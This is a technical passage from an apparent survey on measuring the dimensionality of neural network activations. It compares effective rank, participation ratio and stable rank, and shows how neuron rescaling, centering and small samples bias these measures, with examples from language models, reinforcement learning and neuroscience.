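Many researchers count principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, instead of setting a tolerance. They add up the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from the largest down and report how many they need to reach a chosen share of the total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines the number of dimensions a model uses as the number needed to reach 95 percent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares models and layers at 50, 70 and 90 percent.

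Rescaling affects this count even more easily. With 1,000 exactly uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, 90 percent of the variance takes 900 components. If one neuron is multiplied by $a$, its share of the total becomes

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+999}.$$

Multiplying one neuron by 95 raises its share of the variance to 90 percent, so the 90 percent count falls from 900 to 1. Multiplying it by 315 raises its share to 99 percent, so the 99 percent count also falls to 1. With the factor of 2,000 from the previous example, that neuron accounts for 99.975 percent of the variance.

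*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that a small number of components, often less than 10 percent of the width, hold nearly all the variance in hidden states for texts on a given topic. It concludes from this that high-level meaning lies in low-dimensional subspaces, but acknowledges that components with less variance may encode finer distinctions. This count of components can't rule that out, because it measures where the activations vary most, and a model can use small variations.

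Such concentration also occurs in real models without any rescaling. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in layers 3 to 7 of the language model Pythia-160M, one component held between 90.8 and 93.3 percent of the variance, so the 90 percent count in those layers is 1. After the final normalization, the first component held 6 percent. In untrained copies of the model, it held no more than about 5 percent at any layer.

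*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compared how variance is distributed in six language models with how many dimensions the models need. At the final layer, the GPT-2 models concentrated their variance in few directions, while Pythia and the Qwen models spread it out. Yet all six needed 70 to 90 percent of their width to stay within 5 percent of normal behavior. So a low dimension count based on variance is poor evidence that a model could do without the remaining dimensions, even where normalization prevents arbitrary rescaling.

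### A collapse claim from reinforcement learning

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) based a well-known claim about collapsing representations on a thresholded count. They studied networks that predict the future reward of each available action and learn partly from targets produced by an earlier copy of the same network, a method known as bootstrapping. For the last hidden layer, they counted how many singular values were needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of them all. When they trained agents on fixed recordings of Atari games, the count often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 neurons, and performance generally fell along with it. They concluded that bootstrapping makes a large network behave like a small one.

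Because this count adds singular values instead of their squares, a single large neuron affects it less. In the 1,000-neuron example, the factor of 2,000 lowers it only from 990 to 971. Several large neurons can still lower it a lot. In a ReLU layer of 512 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, multiplying 50 of them by 1,000 lowers the count from 507 to 50 without changing any prediction. A count of 50 is in the middle of the range that Kumar and colleagues reported.

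That calculation doesn't show that unequal scales caused their result, and they had other evidence. In a small gridworld where they could compute the correct values, they measured how well a linear function of the hidden layer could fit those values, and the error rose as the count fell. An exact linear fit can undo any rescaling, so this test is better evidence of lost information than the count.

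Two years later, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link between this count and performance over a much wider range of training settings. Agents with higher counts did better within a narrow range like the earlier one, but across the broad range the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. On two Atari games, the relationship was strong for ReLU networks and absent for tanh networks. Agents trained to imitate the recorded actions had much higher counts than the reward-predicting agents but scored lower.

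They also found that high learning rates left many ReLU neurons dead, which rescaling can't do. The number of dead neurons closely tracked the fall in the count, so at least part of the late collapse was a loss of exact rank. Dead neurons didn't explain the brief collapse early in training, which didn't harm performance.

Later work has also found cases where low rank and training failure did not occur together. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) trained networks on a series of tasks. Those using CReLU, which keeps the positive and negative parts of each input as separate neurons, had the highest thresholded rank in every setting, including some where they lost much of their ability to learn new tasks. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026), about three quarters of the neurons were dormant on HalfCheetah, a simulated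 running task, and the rank met the paper's definition of collapse, but the predicted rewards did not diverge.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so comparing these results with others requires checking the formula. Kumar and colleagues call their 99 percent count "effective rank", while *Plasticine* (2025) calls it "stable rank". *CAST* uses "effective rank" for the number of singular values above a threshold, and *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* uses it for the participation ratio. Nazari and Rusch's *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) uses it for what most others call stable rank. The entropy-based definition comes from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank*.

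## Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank

A cutoff counts each direction as either one or zero. Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank use no cutoff, and instead depend on how evenly the variance is spread over the directions. All three can start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, each divided by their total:

$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

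In terms of these shares, the measures are

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad \text{stable rank}=\frac{1}{\max_i p_i}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares and the others have none, all three measures equal $k$. For uneven spectra they usually differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

### One family of counts

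Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a habitat where a few species are common and many are rare. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, applies their solution to spectra. It is a count with an adjustable order $q$:

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At order 0, every nonzero share becomes 1, so $D_0$ is the exact rank. Order 0 is the only order that ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues, since at any positive order a larger share adds more to the sum. Order 2 gives the participation ratio.

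The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, so we define $D_1$ as its limit there. The logarithm of $D_q$ is $\ln(\sum_i p_i^q)$ divided by $1-q$, and the numerator and denominator both go to zero as $q$ approaches 1. The ratio of their derivatives approaches the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, so $D_1$ is the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective rank. As $q$ goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum and $D_q$ approaches the stable rank.

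Higher orders give smaller counts. $D_q$ is 1 divided by a kind of average of the nonzero variance shares, with each share weighted by its own size. This average is the harmonic mean at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1, the ordinary mean at order 2, and the maximum at infinity. Each of these is larger than the one before unless the shares are all equal.

With eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction holds half the variance and the others hold an eighth each. Half the units of variance therefore have the label 1/2 and the other half have the label 1/8. The labels have harmonic mean 1/5, geometric mean 1/4, ordinary mean 5/16 and maximum 1/2. The reciprocals of these values give an exact rank of 5, an effective rank of 4, a participation ratio of 3.2 and a stable rank of 2.

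The gaps can be much larger in a wide layer. If one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the exact rank is 1,001, the effective rank is 63, the participation ratio is 4.0 and the stable rank is 2. The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and its square, so it can't be large if one direction dominates. The effective rank has no such upper bound, because many tiny shares can add a lot of entropy.

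The three measures also differ widely on real data. Del Giudice computed them from the correlations between 30 personality traits, using scores from 617,180 people. The effective rank was 17.5, the participation ratio 10.8 and the stable rank 4.4. He recommends effective rank for general use and participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, and considers stable rank too insensitive for most purposes because it depends only on the largest share. *BenchScope* (2026), which measures how many separate abilities a set of AI benchmarks tests, prefers participation ratio because overstating the number of abilities would make the set look broader than it is.

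### Different shapes with the same participation ratio

A single number can't describe a whole spectrum. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues compare two groups of three neurons, one with eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1 and the other with 9, 3 and 3. The first group's cloud of points is shaped like a thick disc and the second's like a cigar, but both have a participation ratio of 25/11.

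| Measure | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 1 | 9, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank (order 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective rank on singular values | 4.76 | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Effective rank on eigenvalues (order 1) | 4.00 | 2.44 | 2.59 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 3.20 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Stable rank (order infinity) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.67 |

The cigar has the higher effective rank, but the disc has the higher stable rank. So even when the scale of every neuron is fixed, researchers who choose different orders can disagree about which of two layers has more dimensions.

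These quantities also do not measure how large the cloud is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about 12 topics and converted the responses into vectors with a text-embedding model. Responses from the same model were, on average, most alike when the topic was time, and about 80 percent of the responses about time across all models compared it to a river. Yet time had the highest participation ratio of the 12 topics and the second-highest effective rank, because the small differences between responses pointed in many directions.

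### Singular values or eigenvalues

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007 for signal-processing problems in which one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank takes only whole-number values, so standard numerical optimization can't minimize it, and they wanted a version that varies smoothly. Their definition normalizes the singular values of the matrix. For the spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, the singular values are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the effective rank is 4.76, compared with 4 if the spectrum itself is normalized.

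Many later papers define effective rank using eigenvalues instead of singular values. Schaeffer and colleagues credit Roy and Vetterli for a definition based on covariance eigenvalues, as does *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024). Applying the original definition to the covariance matrix gives this eigenvalue version, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli's own small examples were matrices of this kind. Applying the definition to the activation matrix gives the singular-value version.

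The effective rank computed from singular values is never smaller than the one computed from eigenvalues, because the participation ratio of the singular values always lies between the two or equals them. This ratio is the square of the singular values' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals $D_2$ of the singular values and $D_{1/2}$ of the eigenvalues, while the effective rank is $D_1$ of either set. The ordering follows because $D_q$ never increases with $q$. In the five-direction example, the effective rank is 4.76 on singular values and 4 on eigenvalues, and the participation ratio of the singular values is 4.5.

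In the example where one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 share the rest, the effective rank is 63 when computed from the eigenvalues and 928 when computed from the singular values. Two papers could therefore cite the same definition and disagree about whether this layer is low-dimensional or nearly full rank.

Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of effective rank is a reason to prefer eigenvalues over singular values when computing it for activations. They take $R$ independent random vectors with the same covariance matrix and form every product of one coordinate from each. If the matrix has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, there are $5^R$ products, and about $4^R$ coefficients are enough to approximate them with a relative error that goes to zero as $R$ grows. The 4 is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues, which are the variances of the vectors. The singular-value version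 has the same interpretation only for hypothetical vectors whose variances equal the real vectors' standard deviations.

Some papers also use the name "effective rank" for participation ratio or stable rank. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by stating the order, and uses "soft rank" for order 1 and "hard rank" for order 2.

### Whether to subtract the mean

Some versions skip centering. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) compute the effective rank from the singular values of the raw activation matrix to evaluate image networks trained without labels. Across 110 models, a higher effective rank generally went with better classification among models trained by the same method. They warn against comparing different methods this way, because rank isn't the only thing that affects performance.

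Without centering, $C+\mu\mu^{\top}$ replaces the covariance matrix $C$, where $\mu$ is the vector of the neurons' mean activations. The extra term acts only along $\mu$. In the earlier two-neuron network, both means are 1.5, and $\mu$ points along the direction that already had the most variance. The larger eigenvalue rises from 2 to 6.5, the smaller stays at 0.5, and the participation ratio falls from 1.47 to 1.15.

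The effect is much stronger in wide ReLU layers, because ReLU activations are never negative and so their means all have the same sign. For 1,000 independent ReLU neurons whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the participation ratio with unlimited data is 1,000 with centering and 9.8 without it. RankMe is much less affected, because taking square roots shrinks the largest eigenvalue relative to the others. Without centering, it is about 956 for the same layer.

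Schaeffer and colleagues centered their vectors before measuring them, then repeated the analysis without centering. Without centering, the values were smaller because the mean direction dominated the spectrum, but the main result was the same, with every reworded prompt they tried producing more varied responses than the original.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty et al., 2026) used two versions of effective rank to pick layers in seven video and multimodal models. One was RankMe, and the other used squared singular values after centering each neuron and dividing it by its standard deviation. Over 21 classification and clustering comparisons, the layer chosen by RankMe scored on average 1.43 percentage points below the best layer. The layer chosen by the other version scored 3.99 points below, which was worse than always taking the last layer (2.49 points below). The two versions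 differ in squaring, centering and scaling, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences gave RankMe its advantage.

### Where neuron scale enters

One can compute the participation ratio without finding any eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, and the sum of their squares is the sum of all its squared entries. Therefore

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\Big(\sum_i C_{ii}\Big)^2}{\sum_i C_{ii}^2+\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2}.$$

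In the two-neuron example, this is $2.5^2$ divided by $2\times1.25^2+2\times0.75^2$, or 1.47.

The formula separates the two causes of an uneven spectrum described earlier. If the neurons vary together, their covariances add to the denominator. If they vary independently, the covariances are zero and the formula gives the participation ratio of the neurons' variances, which equals the number of neurons only if all the variances are equal. Rescaling multiplies $C_{ij}$ by $d_id_j$, so it can change every term.

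Neuroscientists also have to choose a scale. Wang, Mai and colleagues recorded activity across the brains of larval zebrafish with a fluorescent protein that lights up when neurons are active. A neuron's brightness depends partly on how much of the protein it contains, which is unrelated to what it computes, so they rescaled each neuron's activity to average 1 over the moments when it was active. They report that without this step, the covariance matrix was nearly diagonal and the covariances between neurons were badly underestimated. The rescaling didn't make the variances equal, so neurons with different patterns of activity could still carry different weights.

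### Bias from too few inputs

The formulas above describe the spectrum of a given covariance matrix, but researchers estimate that matrix from a limited number of inputs. Small samples make large eigenvalues look too large and small ones too small, so the measures are usually too low. In September 2025, Chun and colleagues calculated this bias for the participation ratio and proposed a correction.

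The bias is easiest to see by comparing inputs instead of neurons. Leaving centering aside, the denominator of the participation ratio is proportional to the average squared inner product between the activation vectors of two inputs. With $N$ inputs, a fraction $1/N$ of the pairs match an input with itself. These self-pairs have large inner products even if different inputs have almost nothing in common, so they inflate the denominator. If the vectors have similar lengths and the true participation ratio is $\gamma$, the squared inner product for two different inputs is on average about $1/\gamma$ of that for a self-pair. Sampling only some of the neurons has a similar effect. With $n$ sampled neurons, the estimate $\hat\gamma$ then satisfies

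$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\approx\frac1N+\frac1n+\frac1\gamma$$

on average, provided that $N$, $n$ and $\gamma$ are all large. The $1/n$ term drops out when one has recorded every neuron in the layer, as one usually can in an artificial network.

Small samples can also understate differences between layers. If two layers have true participation ratios of 100 and 200, their estimates from 48 inputs would be about 32 and 39, a difference of only about 20 percent. Comparing layers on different numbers of inputs is worse, because one layer can get a higher estimate just from having more inputs.

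The correction leaves out the self-pairs. Chun and colleagues write the numerator and denominator as averages of products of activations, and include only products whose inputs are all different and whose neurons are all different. Centering adds terms, some of which involve four inputs, so the method needs at least four. The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias, which Chun and colleagues find negligible except in very small samples. If the inputs are a sample but the neurons are not, one can correct for the inputs alone.

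They first tested the method on artificial data with a true participation ratio of 50 and some added noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the usual estimate was far too low in small samples. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the approximation above gives about 29 instead of 50. They then tested subsets of four brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans. The true values were unknown, so they checked how much each estimate changed with the size of the subset, and the corrected one changed least. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because an estimate can be wrong even if it is stable across subset sizes.

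For a language model, they used Llama 3's activations at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the choice of sentences alone worked as well as the full correction, and correcting for the choice of neurons made almost no difference, as expected when all 4,096 neurons are recorded. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer. It still showed the participation ratio rising toward the middle layers and then falling, but the corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers.

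The method doesn't carry over directly to effective rank, because an entropy can't be written as a ratio of such averages. Del Giudice instead recommends using a standard statistical adjustment to move the sample eigenvalues closer together, then computing any of the measures from the adjusted values. Neither correction removes the effect of neuron scale.

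## How far rescaling can move the spectrum measures

Take four uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1. All four eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1, so every measure gives 4. Now multiply one neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The eigenvalues become 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to

$$\frac{(100+1+1+1)^2}{100^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}=\frac{10{,}609}{10{,}003}=1.06.$$

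The exact rank is still 4, but the stable rank falls to 103/100, or 1.03. The effective rank falls to 1.18 when computed from the eigenvalues, but only to 2.21 when computed from the singular values, which are proportional to 10, 1, 1 and 1.

The table compares this with shrinking one neuron instead, and with enlarging one neuron in a layer of 1,000.

| Measure | 4 neurons, one multiplied by 10 | 4 neurons, one divided by 10 | 1,000 neurons, one multiplied by 10 |
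|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank on singular values | 2.21 | 3.34 | 986 |
| Effective rank on eigenvalues | 1.18 | 3.06 | 723 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 3.02 | 110 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 3.01 | 11 |

As with numerical rank, shrinking a neuron lowers the spectrum measures by at most about one dimension, while enlarging it can lower them to nearly one dimension in total. A single neuron matters less in a wide layer, but scaling one of a thousand neurons by 10 still lowers the participation ratio by 89 percent.

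### Enlarging one neuron drives every measure toward 1

None of these measures can go below 1, and enlarging one active neuron without limit brings them all as close to 1 as one likes. Suppose the neuron had variance $v$, the others have total variance $T$, and we multiply the neuron by $a$. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance in any direction, so it is at least the neuron's own variance, $a^2v$. The stable rank is therefore at most

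$$\frac{a^2v+T}{a^2v},$$

which approaches 1 as $a$ grows. The participation ratio can't exceed the square of the stable rank, so it approaches 1 too. The effective rank also does, because one direction ends up with nearly all the variance. The argument makes no assumption about correlations, so it holds for any layer whose neurons one can rescale separately.

As one neuron is scaled up, the measures fall toward 1 at very different rates. In the layer of 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, multiplying one neuron's output by 49 lowers the participation ratio to 2, while the effective rank computed from singular values is still 874.

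### Correlations limit how high rescaling can go

Rescaling can give the neurons any positive variances, but it can't change their correlations. If neuron $i$ has variance $v_i$ after rescaling and its correlation with neuron $j$ is $r_{ij}$, the squared covariance is $v_iv_jr_{ij}^2$. The participation ratio is then

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}v_iv_jr_{ij}^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared correlation between two neurons drawn at random, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their variances.

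Ecologists have studied the same formula. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, ask which mix of species makes a habitat most diverse when some species resemble each other. One of their measures is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn individuals. This measure becomes the participation ratio if we replace species with neurons, abundance with variance and similarity with squared correlation.

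Their proof therefore gives the ceiling. Let $R$ be the matrix of squared correlations, $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones, and $w=R^{-1}\mathbf 1$. Since $Rw=\mathbf 1$, the sum of the variances equals $w^\top Rv$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)^2=(w^\top Rv)^2\le(w^\top Rw)(v^\top Rv).$$

Dividing by $v^\top Rv$ shows that the participation ratio is at most

$$w^\top Rw=\mathbf 1^\top R^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

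which is the sum of all the entries of $R^{-1}$. The layer reaches this value when its variances are proportional to the entries of $w$.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 and neuron 3 is uncorrelated with both. With equal variances, the participation ratio is $9/(3+2\times0.81)=1.95$. Solving $Rw=\mathbf 1$, where $R$ contains the squared correlations, gives $w=(0.552,\,0.552,\,1)$, so the maximum under rescaling is 2.10. Multiplying neuron 3 by 1.35 reaches this maximum, because neurons 1 and 2 nearly duplicate each other and together have too much weight when the variances are equal. Leinster and Meckes give a parallel example with two similar species of frog and one of newt. Diversity is greatest there when newts make up 47.8 percent of the animals, close to neuron 3's 47.5 percent share of the variance at the maximum.

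Rescaling can't bring this layer's participation ratio near 3, although its exact rank is 3. That requires mixing neurons. The sum and the difference of neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, but the difference has much less variance. Whitening scales up the difference until all three directions have equal variance. A ReLU layer doesn't allow such mixing, but attention values do, so their participation ratio can be anything from just above 1 to the exact rank.

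The maximum effective rank under rescaling has no formula as simple as the one above. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines a weighted diversity score as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. The matrix holds the similarities between items, with row $i$ and column $i$ each multiplied by the square root of item $i$'s weight. When the similarities are correlations between neurons and the weights are the neurons' shares of variance, this score is the effective rank computed from eigenvalues. The entropy is a concave function of the shares, so any local maximum a numerical search finds is the global one.

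| Measure, for the three neurons | Equal variances | Best rescaling | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank on eigenvalues | 2.16 | 2.22 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.95 | 2.10 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.58 | 2.05 | 3 |

### When the ceiling formula fails

The formula gives the ceiling only if $w$ has no negative entry, since a neuron can't have negative variance. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have equal variances and a correlation of 0.2, and neuron 3 is their sum. Its squared correlation with each is 0.6. The formula gives 2.00, but its solution $w=(1.25,\,1.25,\,-0.5)$ assigns neuron 3 a negative variance. The true ceiling is 1.92, which the layer approaches as neuron 3's variance shrinks toward zero. Neuron 3 is strongly correlated with both of the others, so giving it any variance raises the variance-weighted average squared correlation.

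In general, one has to find the nonnegative shares of variance, adding up to 1, that minimize the average squared correlation. This optimization problem is a quadratic program. Leinster and Meckes show that the ecological version can be extremely hard to compute for arbitrary similarities, but squared correlations always form a positive semidefinite matrix, which makes the program convex and so easier to solve.

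Leinster and Meckes also show that the entries are positive if each item's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, this requires typical correlations below about 0.03. The formula can still work when this condition fails, for example when all the correlations are equal.

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, worked out that case while studying recordings from the taste area of rats' brains. If every pair of neurons has correlation $\rho$, the participation ratio is

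$$\frac{1}{\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)g},\qquad g=\frac{\sum_i v_i^2}{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}.$$

Rescaling changes the participation ratio only through $g$, which is smallest when the variances are equal. Even then, the participation ratio stays below $1/\rho^2$. With correlations of 0.5, for example, it stays below 4 for any number of neurons and any scaling. If the neurons form $Q$ groups that are uncorrelated with each other, the upper limit is $Q/\rho^2$.

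Equal variances are the best choice in that symmetric case but can be far from optimal in others. If 990 of a layer's 1,000 neurons duplicate one another and the remaining 10 are independent, equal variances give a participation ratio of 1.02. Shrinking the duplicates until their total variance equals that of one independent neuron raises it to 11.

### How much random differences in scale matter

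The floor and the ceiling come from deliberately chosen factors. To estimate the effect of ordinary variation, suppose a layer has many uncorrelated neurons whose variances differ only because of random scale factors. Let each factor $d$ be lognormal, so that $\ln d$ is normally distributed, with standard deviation $t$. At $t=0.5$, about two thirds of the values of $d$ are within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and 95 percent are within a factor of 2.7.

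If the median factor is 1, the average of $d^k$ is $\exp(k^2t^2/2)$. The participation ratio of $n$ neurons is therefore about

$$n\,\frac{(\text{average of }d^2)^2}{\text{average of }d^4}=n\,\frac{e^{4t^2}}{e^{8t^2}}=n\,e^{-4t^2}.$$

The same calculation gives $n\,e^{-2qt^2}$ for the count of order $q$. The effective rank on eigenvalues is the count of order 1, so rescaling multiplies it by $e^{-2t^2}$. Singular values vary with $d$ instead of $d^2$, which halves the spread of their logarithms and divides the exponent by four, so rescaling multiplies the effective rank on singular values by $e^{-t^2/2}$.

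| Spread of scales, $t$ | Participation ratio left | Effective rank on eigenvalues left | Effective rank on singular values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

So a spread that few people would notice in a histogram of activations can remove almost two thirds of the participation ratio.

The value of 0.02 in the last row is too low for most real layers. The neurons that contribute most to the average of $d^4$ have values of $\log d$ about $4t$ standard deviations above the mean. At $t=0.5$ that is two standard deviations, and a layer of a thousand neurons has about 23 beyond that point. At $t=1$ it is four standard deviations, and only about one neuron in 30,000 is that far out. A layer without such neurons will have a higher participation ratio than the formula predicts.

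The effect of rescaling depends on the shape of the factors' distribution as well as its spread. In the pruning test described earlier, Asiaee drew factors whose logarithms were uniformly distributed over a fixed range. For uncorrelated neurons with equal variances, factors drawn this way between 0.1 and 10 would reduce the participation ratio to 22 percent of its original value, and factors between 0.01 and 100 would reduce it to 11 percent. In a large enough layer, lognormal factors with the same spread as the narrower range would reduce it to less than 0.1 percent, because they have no upper limit.

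### Why wide, correlated layers are less sensitive

Correlations put a ceiling on the participation ratio, but they can also protect it from random differences in scale. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, write the participation ratio of $n$ neurons as

$$\frac{n}{1+v^2+(n-1)(m^2+s^2)}.$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of their covariances, all divided by the mean variance. The number of neurons multiplies the covariance terms but not $v^2$. In the recordings from mouse visual cortex, $v$ was much larger than $m$ and $s$, so differences in variance largely determined the participation ratio of small groups of neurons. In large populations, many weak correlations mattered more.

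If the scale factors have nothing to do with the correlations, $m^2+s^2$ is close to the average squared correlation between different neurons, whatever the spread of scales. For lognormal factors, $1+v^2$ equals $e^{4t^2}$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons this gives:

| Typical size of a correlation | Participation ratio, equal scales | Participation ratio, $t=0.5$ | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
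| 0 | 4,096 | 1,507 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 2,906 | 1,310 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 94 | 0.96 |

Random scale differences that would remove 63 percent of the participation ratio without correlations remove only 4 percent when correlations are around 0.1. A low participation ratio in a wide layer may therefore come almost entirely from correlations, even if the neurons' scales are visibly unequal. But the effect of rescaling stays this small only if the scale factors are random and moderate. It can be much larger if the largest neurons are also the most correlated, or if one neuron is far larger than the rest.

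### The fourth-power bound

One limit on how far rescaling can move these measures holds for every layer and depends only on $\kappa = d_{\max}/d_{\min}$, the ratio of the largest scale factor to the smallest. Rescaling multiplies each eigenvalue by a factor between $d_{\min}^2$ and $d_{\max}^2$, which is the square of the earlier bound on singular values. This follows from a theorem of Ostrowski, which *Numerical methods for accurate computation of the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices* (2020) states in a more general form.

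In the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues changes by a factor between $d_{\min}^4$ and $d_{\max}^4$, and so does the sum of their squares. The worst case is that one changes by the smallest possible factor and the other by the largest. Hence

$$\frac{1}{\kappa^4}\;\le\;\frac{\text{participation ratio after}}{\text{participation ratio before}}\;\le\;\kappa^4.$$

If the rescaling factors differ by at most 10 percent, the participation ratio can change by at most a factor of 1.46. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the bound is 10,000, which rules out almost nothing.

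For layers that start with uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the bound greatly overstates how far the participation ratio can fall. With factors between 1 and 10, the largest drop comes from scaling about 1 percent of the neurons by 10 and leaving the rest unchanged. This reduces the participation ratio to 3.9 percent of its original value, while the bound allows a drop to 0.01 percent.

Layers that already have a neuron with large variance can come much closer to the bound. Take 2,000 uncorrelated neurons with variance 1 and one with variance 100. The high-variance neuron has under 5 percent of the total variance, but its squared variance makes up 83 percent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The participation ratio is 368. Doubling that neuron's scale lowers the ratio to 36, a factor of 10.3, while the bound is a factor of 16. Suitable examples with more neurons come arbitrarily close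 to 16, so no bound with a smaller power of $\kappa$ holds for every layer.

By the same argument, stable rank changes by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$. No such bound on effective rank holds for every layer width. Suppose each direction in the earlier spectrum is one neuron, so that one neuron holds half the variance and 1,000 share the rest. Doubling the large neuron's activations lowers the effective rank on eigenvalues from 63 to 6.6, while the participation ratio falls only from 4.0 to 1.6. With a million small neurons instead of 1,000, the effective rank falls from 2,000 to 26, a factor of 77. Schaeffer and colleagues note that entropy is more sensitive to a heavy tail of small eigenvalues, and in this example the tail contributes nearly all the entropy. So effective rank isn't always the safer choice, even though it shrinks less under random lognormal scales.

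### How the principal components respond

Landy (2026), in *A Scale Invariance Property of PCA*, asks what happens to the eigenvalues and principal components as one variable's scale changes continuously. Let $a$ be the factor on neuron $k$, and let $\alpha_i$ be neuron $k$'s coordinate in the $i$-th principal component, which has length 1. He shows that

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{da}=\frac{2\lambda_i\alpha_i^2}{a}.$$

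Scaling the neuron up by 1 percent increases the $i$-th eigenvalue by about $2\alpha_i^2$ percent. The eigenvalue grows by about 2 percent if its component lies entirely along the neuron's axis, and doesn't change if the component is perpendicular to it.

Adding up these changes shows how sensitive the participation ratio is to each neuron:

$$\frac{d\ln(\text{participation ratio})}{d\ln a}=4\left(\frac{C_{kk}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}-\frac{\sum_j C_{kj}^2}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2}\right).$$

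The first fraction is the neuron's share of the total variance, and the second is its row's share of the sum of squared covariances. Enlarging the neuron raises the participation ratio if the first fraction is larger and lowers it if the second is larger. For the large neuron among 2,000 small ones, the fractions are 0.05 and 0.83, so enlarging it by 1 percent lowers the participation ratio by about 3.1 percent. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the sensitivity is at most 4 in absolute value, which agrees with the fourth-power bound.

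Landy's main result is that the eigenvalues never cross as the scale changes, unless some component is exactly perpendicular to the neuron's axis. The third-largest component before rescaling therefore turns continuously into the third-largest afterwards. Scaling up one neuron raises every eigenvalue, but none can pass the original value of the next larger one. The largest eigenvalue has none above it, so it alone can grow without limit. One neuron can therefore push all the measures toward 1, even in a layer with many correlated neurons.

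A principal component can keep its rank by variance and still change direction almost completely. Suppose two neurons have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.01. Scaling the first neuron by 2 makes the variances equal. The eigenvalues would cross there if the neurons were uncorrelated, but the small correlation keeps them apart, and the components swap directions instead. Between factors of 1.9 and 2.1, the largest component turns by about 79 degrees, from near one neuron's axis to near the other's. The participation ratio is about 1.995 at both factors.

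Landy suggests that his result may ease some worries about the effect of scale on principal components, provided the changes are not too large and no such near-crossings occur. The result is little evidence that dimension is stable, since eigenvalues can keep their order while one of them comes to account for nearly all the variance. Keeping the order is also a weak form of stability. Landy reports that a finite series of stretches in any direction, not only along the neurons' axes, can turn any full-rank covariance matrix into any other of the same size. Such a series therefore turns the third component of one dataset continuously into the third component of an unrelated one.

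## Intrinsic dimension and its nearest-neighbor estimates

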